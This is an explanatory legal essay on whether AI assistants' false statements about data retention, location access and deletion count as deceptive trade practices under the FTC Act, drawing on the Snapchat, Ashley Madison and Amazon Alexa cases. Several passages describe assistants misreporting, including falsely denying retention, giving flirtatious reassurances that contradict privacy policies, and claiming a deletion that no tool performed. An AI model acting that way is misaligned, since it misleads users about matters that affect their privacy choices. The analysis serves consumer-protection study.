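# Should false AI statements about data handling be treated as deceptive trade practices?

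## What counts as a deceptive trade practice, and how an assistant comes to describe its own data handling

AI assistants answer questions in ordinary language. They include general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, customer service assistants on company websites, and programs that play a character, such as a friend or a romantic partner. Users sometimes ask them what happens to the things they type. An assistant might say that it doesn't keep the conversation when the company in fact stores it on its servers. US consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead customers about things that matter to them, which lawyers call a deceptive trade practice. But that law developed around advertisements, labels and salespeople, and it is not obvious how it applies to a sentence that software composed on the spot and that nobody at the company wrote or approved.

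The example is realistic. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies covering chatbots from six US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They concluded that all six appear to train their models on users' chats by default, and that some keep chats indefinitely. A company that trains on chats must store them at least until training, so a flat "no" would generally be wrong for a user on default settings.

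In *Let's Get Back to Flirting*, Mishevska, Cebe and Rehayee asked 15 "AI boyfriend" apps 16 standard privacy questions, including questions about chat retention, location tracking and deletion, and compared the first reply to each with the app's own privacy policy. On average, 11 of the 16 replies (about 69%) contradicted the policy, and all 15 apps gave at least some replies that did. The researchers could not see what the companies did with the data, so they could compare the replies only with the policies. Romantic characters are also probably an extreme case.

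### The FTC's test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so much of what the agency can do about personal data is hold companies to what they told people.

The FTC (1983) explained what it means by "deceptive" in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee that drew together decades of decided cases. A company's representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. Two commissioners dissented, but the FTC (2025) repeats this test in the current overview of its powers.

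A representation is anything that conveys a factual claim to a consumer, whether a sentence or a settings screen. The FTC treats express and implied claims differently. In an express claim, the words themselves establish the meaning. Answering "no" to "Do you keep this conversation?" is a clear example. The reply "I don't remember past conversations" may be accurate about the model and still imply to the user that the company has no copy. Under the 1983 statement, if reasonable people take a seller's words in two ways, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false meaning. But Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, argues from earlier cases that the FTC needs outside evidence, such as surveys or consumer testimony, when an implied claim is not reasonably clear from the words alone. A vague reassurance is therefore harder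 to prosecute than a plain falsehood, even if it misleads just as many people.

An omission counts as deceptive only when it leaves a false impression uncorrected. An assistant that says it does not know and links to the privacy policy has left out information the user wanted, but it has not obviously misled anyone.

The FTC has to find only that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, not that it actually deceived anyone. A baker is not liable just because a few people mistakenly believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, an example the 1983 statement borrows from an older case. But a claim can be deceptive even if it would mislead only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. When a company aims a product at children or seriously ill people, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim.

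A company whose assistant misdescribes its data handling could reply that its privacy policy gave the correct answer. The FTC has long held that fine print may not correct a misleading message, and privacy policies for these products are unusually poor corrections. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, examined the policies of 11 language model providers and found that they were about 54% longer than those of traditional software and required some college education to read. People may well ask the assistant because they do not want to read the policy.

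The stronger reply seems to be that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, so no reasonable person relies on them. The FTC does consider how familiar the public is with a product. But someone who has seen an assistant get a date or a citation wrong might still expect it to know the basic rules of its own service, as a customer expects a shop assistant to know the shop's returns policy. A regulator would want survey evidence on whether most users do expect this.

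The remaining element is materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims are material because businesses promote what they believe customers care about, a rationale it took from a Supreme Court opinion. That rationale doesn't fit an assistant's answer well, because nobody at the company chose to make the claim. But the user's question can itself be evidence of materiality, since people seldom ask whether a product keeps their words unless the answer matters to them. The claim also doesn't have to affect a purchase. One of the FTC's examples is a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which concerned what owners did with cars they already had. Similarly, a user who types in a diagnosis after being told the product won't keep it has changed their conduct in the relevant way.

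A company can try to rebut the presumption with some evidence. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 users of conversational agents in which only 7% had opted out of letting companies train on their data, which might suggest that most people do not care much. But many participants in the survey misunderstood what opting out or requesting deletion would achieve, so the low figure may partly reflect confusion.

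A company's motive is irrelevant to its liability for deception. Sayyed, who criticises much of the FTC's recent thinking on AI, accepts this as well settled and cites a 2005 federal appeals decision. The rationale is that the law protects the consumer's choice, and a false belief distorts that choice equally whether the company created it deliberately or through carelessness. What a company knew can still make the FTC's case easier, because the agency presumes a claim is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that it was false. It is less certain whether the FTC would pursue an unintended error, because a policy it proposed in 2026 distinguishes such errors from deliberate design.

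### Who enforces the law, and what they can obtain

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a misled user cannot sue under it. When the agency has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. The company can then settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it accepts an order without admitting liability. The FTC normally opens the proposed order to public comment for thirty days before deciding whether to finalise it. The final order binds the company even though no court has ruled on the allegations. Many of the best-known privacy cases ended this way, and they are better evidence of what the FTC will allege than of what a judge would accept.

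A company that contests the complaint goes before an administrative law judge, then the full Commission, and can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. If it loses, the FTC orders it to stop the practice. The FTC can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction.

It is now harder for the FTC to recover money. For decades it used Section 13(b) of the Act, which lets it seek injunctions, to recover refunds and profits as well. In April 2021 the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise such monetary relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). To recover money for a first violation of Section 5, the agency now has to win an administrative order and then bring a second case in federal court, where it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". The agency's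 overview from July 2025 still mentions only injunctions under Section 13(b).

Intent, or something close to it, therefore matters again when it comes to remedies. If an assistant wrongly tells users that the company keeps nothing, and nobody at the company knew, the FTC could plausibly obtain an order to stop, but it would struggle to show dishonesty. Unread complaints or test results in the company's files would improve the FTC's chances. If the users paid nothing for the service, it is unclear what the company would refund.

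Once a final order is in place, including a consent order, a company that violates it owes a civil penalty for each violation. These penalties could add up quickly for a product that repeats the same false answer to many people. Some other federal statutes, such as the one on children's online privacy, allow penalties without an earlier order. After the FTC has fully litigated a practice and issued an order, it can also seek penalties from companies that were not party to the case but knowingly do the same thing. A settlement does not give it that power, so its habit of settling limits which companies it can penalize.

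State law fills part of the gap. Each state has its own ban on deceptive practices, which its attorney general enforces, and most states let consumers sue as well. These laws vary a good deal, but they often allow civil penalties or damages for a first violation. A state attorney general may therefore be the more serious financial threat when an assistant makes a false statement.

### Where the assistant's answer comes from

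An assistant runs on a language model, which writes its reply a small piece at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. That choice depends partly on the huge body of text the model learned from during training, and partly on the system prompt, a set of instructions that the deployer (the company offering the product) places before the user's first message. The deployer may also connect tools, such as web search or account lookup, whose results are added to the text the model is continuing.

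When a model says that a company does not store a user's data, it has not checked the company's servers. Unless someone wrote the storage rule into the system prompt or connected a tool that returns it, the model can base its answer only on its training. The result can be what researchers call a hallucination, a fluent false statement that nobody intended.

Training is a poor guide to an assistant's own data handling because privacy policies change often. Tao and colleagues counted 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, and 13 of Anthropic's between February 2023 and May 2025, or about one every two to three months for each company. Not every edit concerns storage, but the edits clustered in the passages on what the provider itself collects. A model learns from text up to some date and then stays in service, so it may repeat a rule that the company has since dropped.

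Even for a fully up-to-date model, the correct answer about data handling varies. The developer, the company that trains a model, may license it to many deployers, each with its own storage rules, so a statement that is true in one product may be false in another. Within one product, the answer can depend on the user's settings. The rules may also be spread across several documents. King and colleagues found that OpenAI relied on at least six separate policies.

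The word "you" in a user's question is also ambiguous, because it can mean the model or the company. A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, and descriptions of language models often include this fact. "I don't store our conversations" is therefore a natural answer for a model to produce, even when the user was asking about the company. This confusion plausibly accounts for a fair share of the false denials, though it would take experiments to show how large a share.

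A deployer's instructions can also lead an assistant to misdescribe its data handling. Mishevska and colleagues recorded characters answering privacy questions with flirtation or vows of devotion, including "It's just you and me" in cases where the app's policy disclosed data sharing. A character set up by the deployer to be affectionate and reassuring will tend to reassure users about any subject, including their data.

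This way of producing answers can raise a legal problem even when the answers are true. The FTC also treats an advertisement as deceptive if the advertiser lacked a reasonable basis for its claims, because an objective claim normally implies that the speaker has grounds for it. An assistant that says "we delete chats after 30 days" based only on training text may happen to be right, but the user would reasonably assume that the answer had a more reliable source. The doctrine concerns advertising, and applying it to a chat reply would be a new step.

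### Three kinds of statement about data

A data-handling statement is a claim about what data a product collects, uses, shares, keeps or deletes. These statements can be wrong in different ways, so it helps to group them by what would make them true.

Some statements describe company practice, for example "we do not use chats for training". Their truth depends on contracts, server settings and policy decisions that neither the model nor the user can observe. The remedy is fairly simple in principle, since the deployer knows its own rules and can supply them to the model. A company would therefore find it hard to argue that it could not have provided the correct answer.

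Other statements describe present access, such as "I cannot see your location." The model has some evidence for these, because the conversation includes anything the deployer has inserted, such as the user's city. But the app may hold a location that it passes to the model only when a request calls for it, such as a search for nearby restaurants. Before that request, the denial is accurate about the model's input but misleading about the product. Users sometimes catch this error when the assistant later uses the information it denied having.

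A third kind of claim reports a completed action, as in "I have deleted it." It is true only if software carried out the deletion. A model with no deletion tool can still produce the sentence, because in ordinary writing a confirmation usually follows such a request. Even a deletion tool may remove a file from the user's view but leave copies in logs or backups. The FTC's 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices, which seems to fit this case closely. The harm is also distinctive, because a user who believes the file is gone will stop trying to get rid of it.

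Users have little way to check whether their data has been deleted. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of user-reported chatbot risks, includes complaints from users of Google's Gemini that their data persisted after steps that would normally erase it. Those complaints concern the product's deletion controls and are based on what users could see from outside. Privacy made up only 3.85% of the risks in the study, which could mean that such problems are rare or that people seldom notice them.

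### "Deceptive" in law and "deception" in AI research

AI researchers usually define deception more narrowly than the FTC does. In their usage, a model deceives when it represents the correct answer internally but gives a different one, particularly if doing so serves some goal. Some ask only whether a system reliably produces false beliefs that serve an end, but neither definition covers honest mistakes.

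The mistaken "no" will often be sincere in the researchers' sense, as when the model repeats an old policy it absorbed. The user still comes away with a false belief about something that matters to them, and Section 5 addresses that belief. Conversely, a model might state something that it represents as false, but on a matter so trivial or in a setting so plainly fictional that no reasonable consumer would act on it. Researchers would want to study that statement, though the FTC would have no reason to bring a case over it.

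Deception in law and deception in the research sense require different evidence. To show the first, an investigator needs the conversation, the facts about the company's storage, and evidence of how reasonable users understood the reply. Whether the company is legally responsible for the assistant's words is a separate question. To show the second, a researcher has to find out what the model represented as true, for instance by asking the same question in many different ways or by examining the model's internal activity. A reply could be deceptive in law without being deceptive in the research sense. Honesty training, which teaches a model to assert only what its information supports and to admit what it does not know, might turn a false "no" into "I don't know", but it cannot supply a retention period that nobody gave the model.

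## Snapchat and Ashley Madison: false promises of deletion, 2014 and 2016

The FTC pursued companies over false claims about personal data well before AI assistants became common. Two of its cases concern promises to delete data. In 2014 it charged Snapchat, a messaging company that told users their photos would vanish within seconds, and in 2016 it charged the owner of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Both companies settled. The Snapchat case is useful because the FTC found claims about data in many places, including a sign-up screen. In the Ashley Madison case, some of the misleading messages came from software.

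### What Snapchat told its users

Snapchat launched on iPhones in September 2011 and on Android phones in October 2012. Users sent photos or videos, called "snaps," and chose how many seconds the recipient could view them. By September 2013 users were sending more than 350 million snaps a day. That year EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, complained to the FTC after a researcher found a way to retrieve photos that should have disappeared (EPIC, *FTC Finalizes Snapchat Settlement*, 2015).

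The FTC announced a settlement with Snapchat in May 2014 and made it final that December. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Snapchat, Inc* (2014), has six counts. In each, the agency contrasted something Snapchat told users with what its software did.

| Count | What Snapchat told users | Where and when | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snaps disappear for good when the timer runs out | App store descriptions, from launch to May 2013 (iPhone) or June 2013 (Android); website FAQ, October 2012 to October 2013 | Recipients could save photos and videos with free or cheap tools |
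| 2 | The sender will hear about any screenshot | App store descriptions, same dates; website FAQ, October 2012 to February 2013 | On iPhones running software older than iOS 7, two quick presses of the Home button avoided the alert |
| 3 | The app does not "ask for, track, or access" location | Privacy policy, June 2011 to February 2013 | From October 2012 the Android app sent location data to an analytics company |
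| 4 | Finding friends uses only the mobile number the user enters (implied) | The app's "Find Friends" screen, until September 2012 | The app also collected every name and number in the user's address book |
| 5 | Finding friends uses only an email address, phone number and Facebook ID | Privacy policy, June 2011 to February 2013 | The same address book collection |
| 6 | Snapchat uses "the best security practices", later "reasonable" measures | Privacy policy, from June 2011 | Weak checks let attackers match 4.6 million usernames to phone numbers |

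The first count concerned the timer, which ran only inside Snapchat's own app. Other developers wrote apps that logged in to Snapchat's servers, downloaded a snap and ignored the timer. A security researcher had warned the company in June 2012 that such a tool would be "pretty easy" to write, and by the time of the complaint ten of them on Google Play had been downloaded as many as 1.7 million times. Videos were even easier to keep, because the app saved them in a part of the phone's storage that other programs could read. A recipient could connect the phone to a computer and copy the file. Snapchat did not begin encrypting those files until October 2013.

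Snapchat's promise therefore failed on the recipient's phone, not on the company's servers. In *Our Agreement with the Maryland Attorney General* (2014), a statement about a parallel state settlement, Snapchat wrote that neither agency had ever questioned its promise to delete viewed snaps from its own servers, and that the investigations had largely concerned how well users understood that recipients could save snaps. The first point fits the FTC complaint. The second amounts to arguing that reasonable users knew snaps could be saved, and because Snapchat settled, nobody had to produce evidence on it.

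Edith Ramirez, then chair of the FTC, answered a question about the outside tools at a public lunch. According to Covington & Burling's lawyers in The National Law Review's *Snapchat Settles Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Charges*, she said the agency was not holding Snapchat liable for what unrelated developers did. But she said a company has to revise its privacy claims once it is on notice that others are widely marketing tools that undermine them. Strictly, Snapchat's claim was as false before the warnings as after them, so her answer may mainly reflect which cases the agency thinks are worth bringing.

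Of the places where Snapchat made these claims, the FAQ page most resembles a conversation with an assistant. The page included the question of whether anyone could view an image after the time ran out, and Snapchat's answer began with "No". An assistant that gives the same answer to the same question makes the same claim, and the FTC's count did not depend on the format. The difference is that somebody at Snapchat presumably wrote or approved the FAQ answer, and the company left it up for a year.

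Snapchat had published its denial about location data by June 2011, and the FTC did not allege that it was false then. The problem began in October 2012, when the company built an outside analytics service into its Android app and the app started sending that service location data from Wi-Fi and mobile networks. The denial stayed in the privacy policy for about four more months. This could easily happen without anyone lying if engineers add a component and nobody tells whoever maintains the policy. The FTC did not allege that this was the cause or that Snapchat lied deliberately.

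### The sign-up screen as a representation

The fourth count matters most for assistants because it rests on the app's interface alone. During registration, the app displayed the prompt "Enter your mobile number to find your friends on Snapchat!" The prompt was literally accurate, since Snapchat did use the number to look for friends. But the app also collected the names and phone numbers of everyone in the user's address book without saying so. The FTC alleged that by asking for the user's mobile number, Snapchat implied that it would collect only that number.

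In the fifth count, the agency charged the same collection again, based on the wording of the privacy policy. By charging the screen and the policy separately, it treated the screen as a representation in its own right. On this view, Snapchat misled even users who never opened the policy.

The FTC treated the implied claim on the sign-up screen as ending in September 2012, when Apple began notifying iPhone users whenever an app accessed their address book. Android had also told users that Snapchat might access their location, but the FTC still charged the company for denying that it did. Perhaps a notice at the moment of collection corrects a false claim better than a general warning about what an app may do. It probably also mattered that Snapchat expressly denied accessing location, while the sign-up screen's claim was only implied. If so, a permission screen would do little to correct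 an assistant that flatly denies having a user's location.

If a prompt above a text box can convey a claim about data, a sentence in a chat window surely can. The settlement did not resolve whether ordinary users understood the prompt as a promise about everything else the app might collect. On Sayyed's reading of the case law, the FTC might have needed a survey to prove in court that they did.

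### What the Snapchat order requires

Snapchat neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a statement, *Our Agreement with the FTC* (2014), it wrote that while building the product it had not paid enough attention to being "more precise" with users.

The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Snapchat, Inc* bars Snapchat from misrepresenting "in any manner" the extent to which it or its products protect the privacy of users' information. The FTC's examples match the complaint and include how far Snapchat deletes viewed messages and which categories of information it collects. The company also had to set up a privacy programme, put a named employee in charge of it, test its controls, and hire an outside assessor to report every two years for twenty years. The settlement did not require a payment. When the FTC announced it, the agency said the maximum civil penalty was $16,000 for each violation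 of a final order. That maximum has since risen to $53,088, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*.

The order lasts until at least 23 December 2034, so it bound the company when it added an AI assistant to the app. Its wording seems broad enough to cover the assistant, since it bans misrepresentations made "in any manner", not only in policies and advertisements, and the protected information includes precise location and the content of messages. The record-keeping terms fit less well, because they require Snapchat to keep its privacy statements to consumers for five years, along with the materials it relied on in making them. If an assistant's replies count as such statements, the company may have to store the conversations in which they appear, which probably nobody intended in 2014.

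### Ashley Madison's "Full Delete"

At Ashley Madison, the company itself kept the data. Ruby Corp., a Toronto company formerly called Avid Life Media, ran the site through its subsidiaries. The FTC counted almost 19 million profiles created by people in the United States, about 16 million of them male. Users gave the site their names, photographs, payment details and sexual preferences. Many would have wanted to be able to leave without a trace, and Ruby told people signing up that they could delete their "digital trail".

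The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes two options that Ashley Madison users saw when they clicked "Delete Profile". "Basic Deactivation" was free and reversible. It hid the profile from searches, but people the user had already communicated with could still see the profile and messages. "Full Delete" cost $19, and Ruby listed what it would remove, including the profile, photographs, site usage history, personally identifiable information and all messages, even those in other people's mailboxes.

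In many cases Ruby took the profile off the site within 48 hours but kept personal information for up to 12 months. It did so in case customers disputed their card payments, according to the New York attorney general's release, *$17.5 million settlement with owner of AshleyMadison.com* (2016). But photographs and some chats, nicknames and sexual preferences stayed on the system even after that period. In other cases Ruby failed to remove the profile from its internal systems.

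In its deception count, the FTC challenged Ruby's promise to delete everything, not data retention as such. A company can have decent reasons to keep billing records after a customer leaves. But Ruby told customers only after they had paid that it would keep some information for "6-12 months due to legal and financial reasons". Showing the same notice clearly before the purchase might have defeated much of the count, though it would not have helped with the data that Ruby never deleted.

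There was little doubt that the promise of deletion was material, since customers paid for it as a separate product. Between December 2012 and December 2015, 125,714 US consumers spent $2,388,566 on Full Delete. In August 2015 hackers published information on more than 36 million customers, including people who had bought Full Delete. Until then, a customer who checked the site would have seen that the profile was gone and had little reason to suspect that Ruby still held the data.

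### The "engager" profiles

Ruby also misled customers about who was writing to them. Until August 2014, its staff created fake accounts, which the company called engager profiles, to draw people into using the site. There were 28,417 of them in 2014, all but three female. Staff built them from the information and photographs of real members who had been inactive for at least a year. According to the New York release, *$17.5 million settlement with owner of AshleyMadison.com*, the company sometimes cropped or hid the faces.

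These accounts sent "winks" (a free way to show interest), automated replies and stock messages to members who had no credits and had to pay to write back or start a live chat. The FTC alleged that members could not tell these messages from real ones, and that many upgraded to paid membership as a result. In its second count, it charged Ruby with representing, expressly or by implication, that the messages came from actual women who were interested in the recipients.

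Even a stock greeting, which makes no factual claim on its face, misled people because it appeared to come from a woman's account.

The FTC attributed all of these messages to Ruby. It wrote that the "Defendants" sent them, and it did not distinguish messages sent by software from any typed by employees. It did not argue for the attribution, presumably because there was nobody else to attribute the messages to, as Ruby had created the accounts and collected the money.

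A company that offers an assistant is in a similar position in some respects, because it chose to put the software in front of customers and the replies appear inside its product. But Ruby's staff presumably wrote or approved the stock messages, and Ruby knew that the women did not exist. The case is decent evidence that the FTC will treat automated messages as the company's own, though much weaker evidence that it would do so when software composed a false sentence without anyone at the company knowing.

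Before the Ruby case, another dating site, JDI Dating, had paid $616,165 in an October 2014 settlement over similar practices, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016). The federal and state remedies against Ruby differed. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) bars Ruby from misrepresenting its use of engager profiles or whether it created a given profile. This seems to allow fake profiles that are honestly labeled. In the state settlements, Ruby agreed not to create fake profiles at all, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Owner of Ashley Madison Enters Settlement*.

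### What Ruby paid

The settlement was nominally $17.5 million, but Ruby paid less than a tenth of that. The FTC's share of the judgment was $8.75 million, and the states' share was evidently the other half. The FTC (2016) announced that Ruby would pay it $828,500 and the same amount to 13 states and the District of Columbia. That comes to $1,657,000, the total ruby (2016) gave in its statement. According to Next TV's *AshleyMadison.com Settles With FTC, States*, Ramirez told reporters that the company could not afford the rest. The unpaid amount was suspended, but it becomes due if Ruby misstated its finances.

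The total was less than the roughly $2.4 million that Ruby had taken from US customers for Full Delete alone. The FTC obtained its half by suing under Section 13(b). The Supreme Court has since ruled that the FTC cannot use that section to obtain money, as Kirkland & Ellis' *The FTC's Newly Rediscovered Penalty Offense Authority* (2022) notes.

### How much weight the settlements carry

The commissioners approved the Snapchat settlement 5-0 and the Ruby settlement 3-0, so the theories do not seem to have been controversial inside the agency. But no judge decided whether Snapchat's prompt implied what the FTC alleged, or whether an automated wink is a representation by the company. Ruby, like Snapchat, neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it agreed that the court would take the facts in the complaint as true in any later civil suit by the FTC.

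Companies also settle for reasons that have little to do with the strength of the case. Neither Snapchat nor Ruby had much to gain from years of litigation. Snapchat paid the FTC nothing and had already changed most of the wording at issue. Ruby was short of money and had just been through a notorious data breach.

In *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered what other companies can learn from such settlements. Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times, and the FTC alleged that its weak security was an unfair practice. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required. The FTC pointed to its earlier complaints and consent orders. The judges agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were "of little use" for working out the law's specific requirements, because companies that sign them admit no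 liability and the orders mostly set out what one company must do in future. But they found the complaints more helpful, since a business can read what the FTC alleged against another company and see that the agency might challenge its own conduct too. They compared the allegations against Wyndham with those in an earlier complaint and found close matches.

*Wyndham* concerned unfairness, which requires weighing harms against benefits. The deception test is more definite, so a company would probably have more trouble claiming it lacked notice about a false statement. Under the court's approach, the Snapchat complaint gives fair notice to any company whose assistant wrongly denies collecting location data. The company could still argue that it had no notice about statements it didn't write, and neither settlement resolves that question.

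In both cases, people apparently wrote or approved the text that the FTC challenged, since the FTC gave no sign that software had composed it. That made the false claims easy to find and fix. Snapchat reported in May 2014 that it had already resolved most of the agency's concerns by improving its privacy policy, app description and in-app notices. A company whose AI assistant gives a false answer may have no fixed text to edit, and the next user who asks may get a different answer.

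## Amazon's Alexa: data kept after users asked for deletion, 2023

Amazon told users of Alexa, its voice assistant, that they could delete their voice recordings and location data, but its delete buttons removed some copies and left others in its databases. In May 2023 the US Justice Department sued Amazon over this on the FTC's behalf, a week after Amazon's lawyers signed a settlement. The disputed claims were on web pages and settings screens, and the government did not accuse Alexa of giving false answers. The case is still relevant to AI assistants, because an assistant's statement that "I've deleted that" is true only if the data is gone from the same kind of databases.

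### How one request becomes several records

Amazon's Echo smart speaker listens for a "wake word", usually "Alexa". Until it detects the word, it holds only a short stretch of sound, which it constantly overwrites, as Amazon (2019) explained in a letter to US senator Christopher Coons. After the wake word, the speaker sends audio to Amazon's servers, where software turns the speech into text, identifies the request and responds.

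Amazon now has an audio file and a transcript, and it also keeps the text of Alexa's reply. If the user set an alarm or ordered a pizza, Amazon has a record of that too, and an outside company that handled the order may have its own. The Alexa phone app also asks for permission to collect the user's location to answer questions about local weather or nearby restaurants.

Amazon also used recordings and transcripts to train Alexa's speech recognition. Training produces derived data, meaning anything computed from the originals, such as a model or an inference about the user. Each recording slightly changes the numbers that make up the model, and deleting the file afterwards doesn't undo those changes. The surest way to remove a recording's influence is to retrain the model without it.

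A delete button removes data only from the stores that engineers have connected to it. If a team has copied the data to another store, for example to analyse errors, someone has to make sure that the copy is deleted too. The user sees the item disappear from the screen whether the deletion was complete or partial.

### What Amazon kept

Amazon told users on its settings page that they "have control over all of [their] voice recordings" and could delete them at any time. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), until mid-2019 Amazon responded to a deletion request by deleting the audio and removing both the play button and the text from the user's screen. It kept the transcript in "residual data stores", where it remained available for improving Amazon's products.

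By May 2019, press reports had raised doubts about whether Amazon deleted Alexa users' data when they asked, and Senator Coons asked the company to explain. A spokesman said Amazon deleted transcripts from its "main Alexa systems and many subsystems" and was working on deleting them from the rest, according to Roll Call's *Why does Alexa save transcripts of user conversations?* (2019).

In its formal reply to Coons a month later, Amazon was asked how long it stored transcripts and answered that it kept recordings and transcripts "until the customer chooses to delete them". Its next answer added that it had not yet removed deleted transcripts from all its storage systems. An assistant asked the same question might well give only the first answer. Without the second, that answer is misleading, because it was wrong for any customer whose deleted transcript was still in one of those systems.

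The location data failure was different because Amazon seems to have believed for a time that it had fixed the problem. In February 2018, it discovered that users' deletion requests did not remove some location data from secondary stores. It marked the problem as corrected that October, found in April 2019 that it wasn't, and took corrective action that September. It then found more deletion errors that month, twice in 2020, in February 2021 and in early 2022. Employees regularly used data from these stores to improve Alexa. When the complaint was filed, Amazon had never told the affected users.

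### The counts, and which one carried the penalty

The Justice Department brought two deception counts under Section 5. The count on location data was fairly simple, since Amazon had told users they could delete the data and often had not deleted it when they asked.

The count on voice recordings depended more on interpretation. Amazon had promised to delete "voice recordings", and a transcript is arguably not a recording. The government alleged that the promise implicitly covered transcripts too. The text disappeared along with the play button, which was good evidence for that reading because a user who saw this would naturally conclude that Amazon had deleted both.

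A third count, also under Section 5, alleged unfair practices, which the government can prove without showing that a company made a false statement. It must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The government argued that users could not protect themselves because they could not check whether Amazon had fully carried out their deletion requests. It also alleged that 30,000 Amazon employees had access to users' voice recordings for about a year, and that roughly half of them had no business need for it.

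The fourth count alleged that Amazon had broken the FTC's rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which governs the data that online services collect from children under 13. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings longer than reasonably necessary, failed to give parents complete and truthful notice about deletion, and kept transcripts after parents asked it to delete the recordings.

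Keeping a child's data too long breaks the rule whatever the company told the parents. Amazon said it stored the recordings indefinitely because it needed them to respond to commands, let parents review them and improve speech recognition. The government replied that responding takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping recordings forever.

Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $25 million. The settlement does not divide the sum among the counts, but the government's complaint sought civil penalties only for violations of the COPPA rule, so the penalty was evidently for the children's count. If Alexa had served only adults, the same false promises would probably have led to an order and no payment, because Section 5 limits penalties. The penalty was also small for Amazon, which took in $25 million about every 35 minutes, based on the annual revenue of more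 than $380 billion given in the complaint.

In a public statement, Amazon disagreed with the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law. It pointed to its deletion controls, including the spoken command "Alexa, delete what I just said", and said it had consulted the FTC about COPPA before launching its children's service on Alexa. It did not address the transcripts that remained after users deleted recordings, or the repeated failures to delete location data.

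### What the order requires

A federal judge approved the settlement in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) sets out what Amazon must delete, but its definitions exclude some data.

| Data | Amazon's duty after a deletion request |
|---|---|
| A voice recording and its full transcript | Delete both |
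| GPS location collected through the Alexa app | Delete it |
| Personal information that Alexa collected from a child | Delete it when a parent asks |
| A recording or transcript that Amazon cannot reasonably link to other personal information | None, because the definition excludes it |
| A voice message the user sent to someone else | None, for the same reason |
| Models and other "data products" made before the deletion | None, and Amazon may keep using them |
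| New or improved data products | Do not use the deleted data for them |

The duty to delete applies when a user makes the request through a channel Amazon provides for deletion requests. Amazon's voice command for deletion presumably counts. It may be less clear whether a general AI assistant's chat window does. If it doesn't, and the assistant answers "done" to a typed deletion request, the user has received a false confirmation and the company may not have registered a request.

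Amazon must also delete children's data from Alexa profiles that have been inactive for 18 months, unless a parent asks it to keep the data or the child starts using the profile again. It must run a privacy programme for location data from the Alexa app for 20 years, and each year it must test the programme's safeguards and train the employees who handle deletion.

When the Alexa app asks for location access, Amazon has to link to an explanation of why it collects the data and how users can have it deleted. It must publish a similar explanation for voice data in Alexa's FAQ or somewhere equally prominent, and follow what it publishes. It also had to post a notice about the case for six months, in the same place and on the parents' dashboard.

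The court also barred Amazon from misrepresenting, "expressly or by implication", the extent to which it keeps or deletes voice and location data. The ban covers Alexa and any comparable successor, and it is not limited to written policies. If Alexa falsely told a user that Amazon had deleted a transcript, the government could argue that Amazon had violated the order. Amazon could answer that the order was aimed at the company's own statements rather than Alexa's. No court seems to have decided this question.

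The government could have asked for more on derived data, such as the destruction of models trained on recordings Amazon should have deleted. The FTC now seems less inclined to demand this. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador describing the deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open.

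### What an assistant claims when it says "deleted"

Most users would probably understand "I've deleted your recording" to mean that every copy is gone, so a single surviving transcript can make the statement false. "That recording no longer appears in your history" is much narrower, and software can check it by looking in one place.

An assistant usually cannot check the broader claim. If the deployer has connected it to a deletion tool, the model may receive only a short message that the operation succeeded. In Amazon's system before mid-2019, such a message would have been correct about the audio and would have revealed nothing about the transcript. A model that turned it into "I've deleted what you said" would have been sincere but wrong. (Some assistants report a deletion without having run any tool, which is a separate failure.)

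Telling the assistant the company's deletion rules would not have solved this either. Suppose a careful, honest person at Amazon had written instructions for Alexa about location data in November 2018. The company's records wrongly listed the deletion problem as corrected, so the instructions would have been false, and the author's good faith would not have been a defence to the deception charge. To know that the answer was true, Amazon would have had to test its databases, for example by deleting a marked test record in the ordinary way, then searching every store for it.

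A company should be able to say it has deleted a request even if some trace of it remains. Amazon pointed out to Coons that customers who delete the recording in which they set a recurring alarm still want the alarm to go off. That seems right, and no reasonable user would feel deceived when it did. A transcript is different because it contains the words the user was trying to erase. Trained models and transcripts with the identifying details removed are harder to judge, and a regulator would need evidence of what users expect. An assistant could avoid the problem by telling the user that Amazon has deleted the recording and the transcript, that the alarm is still set, and that models already trained on the recording remain in use, provided that someone has confirmed each of these.

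### Later cases

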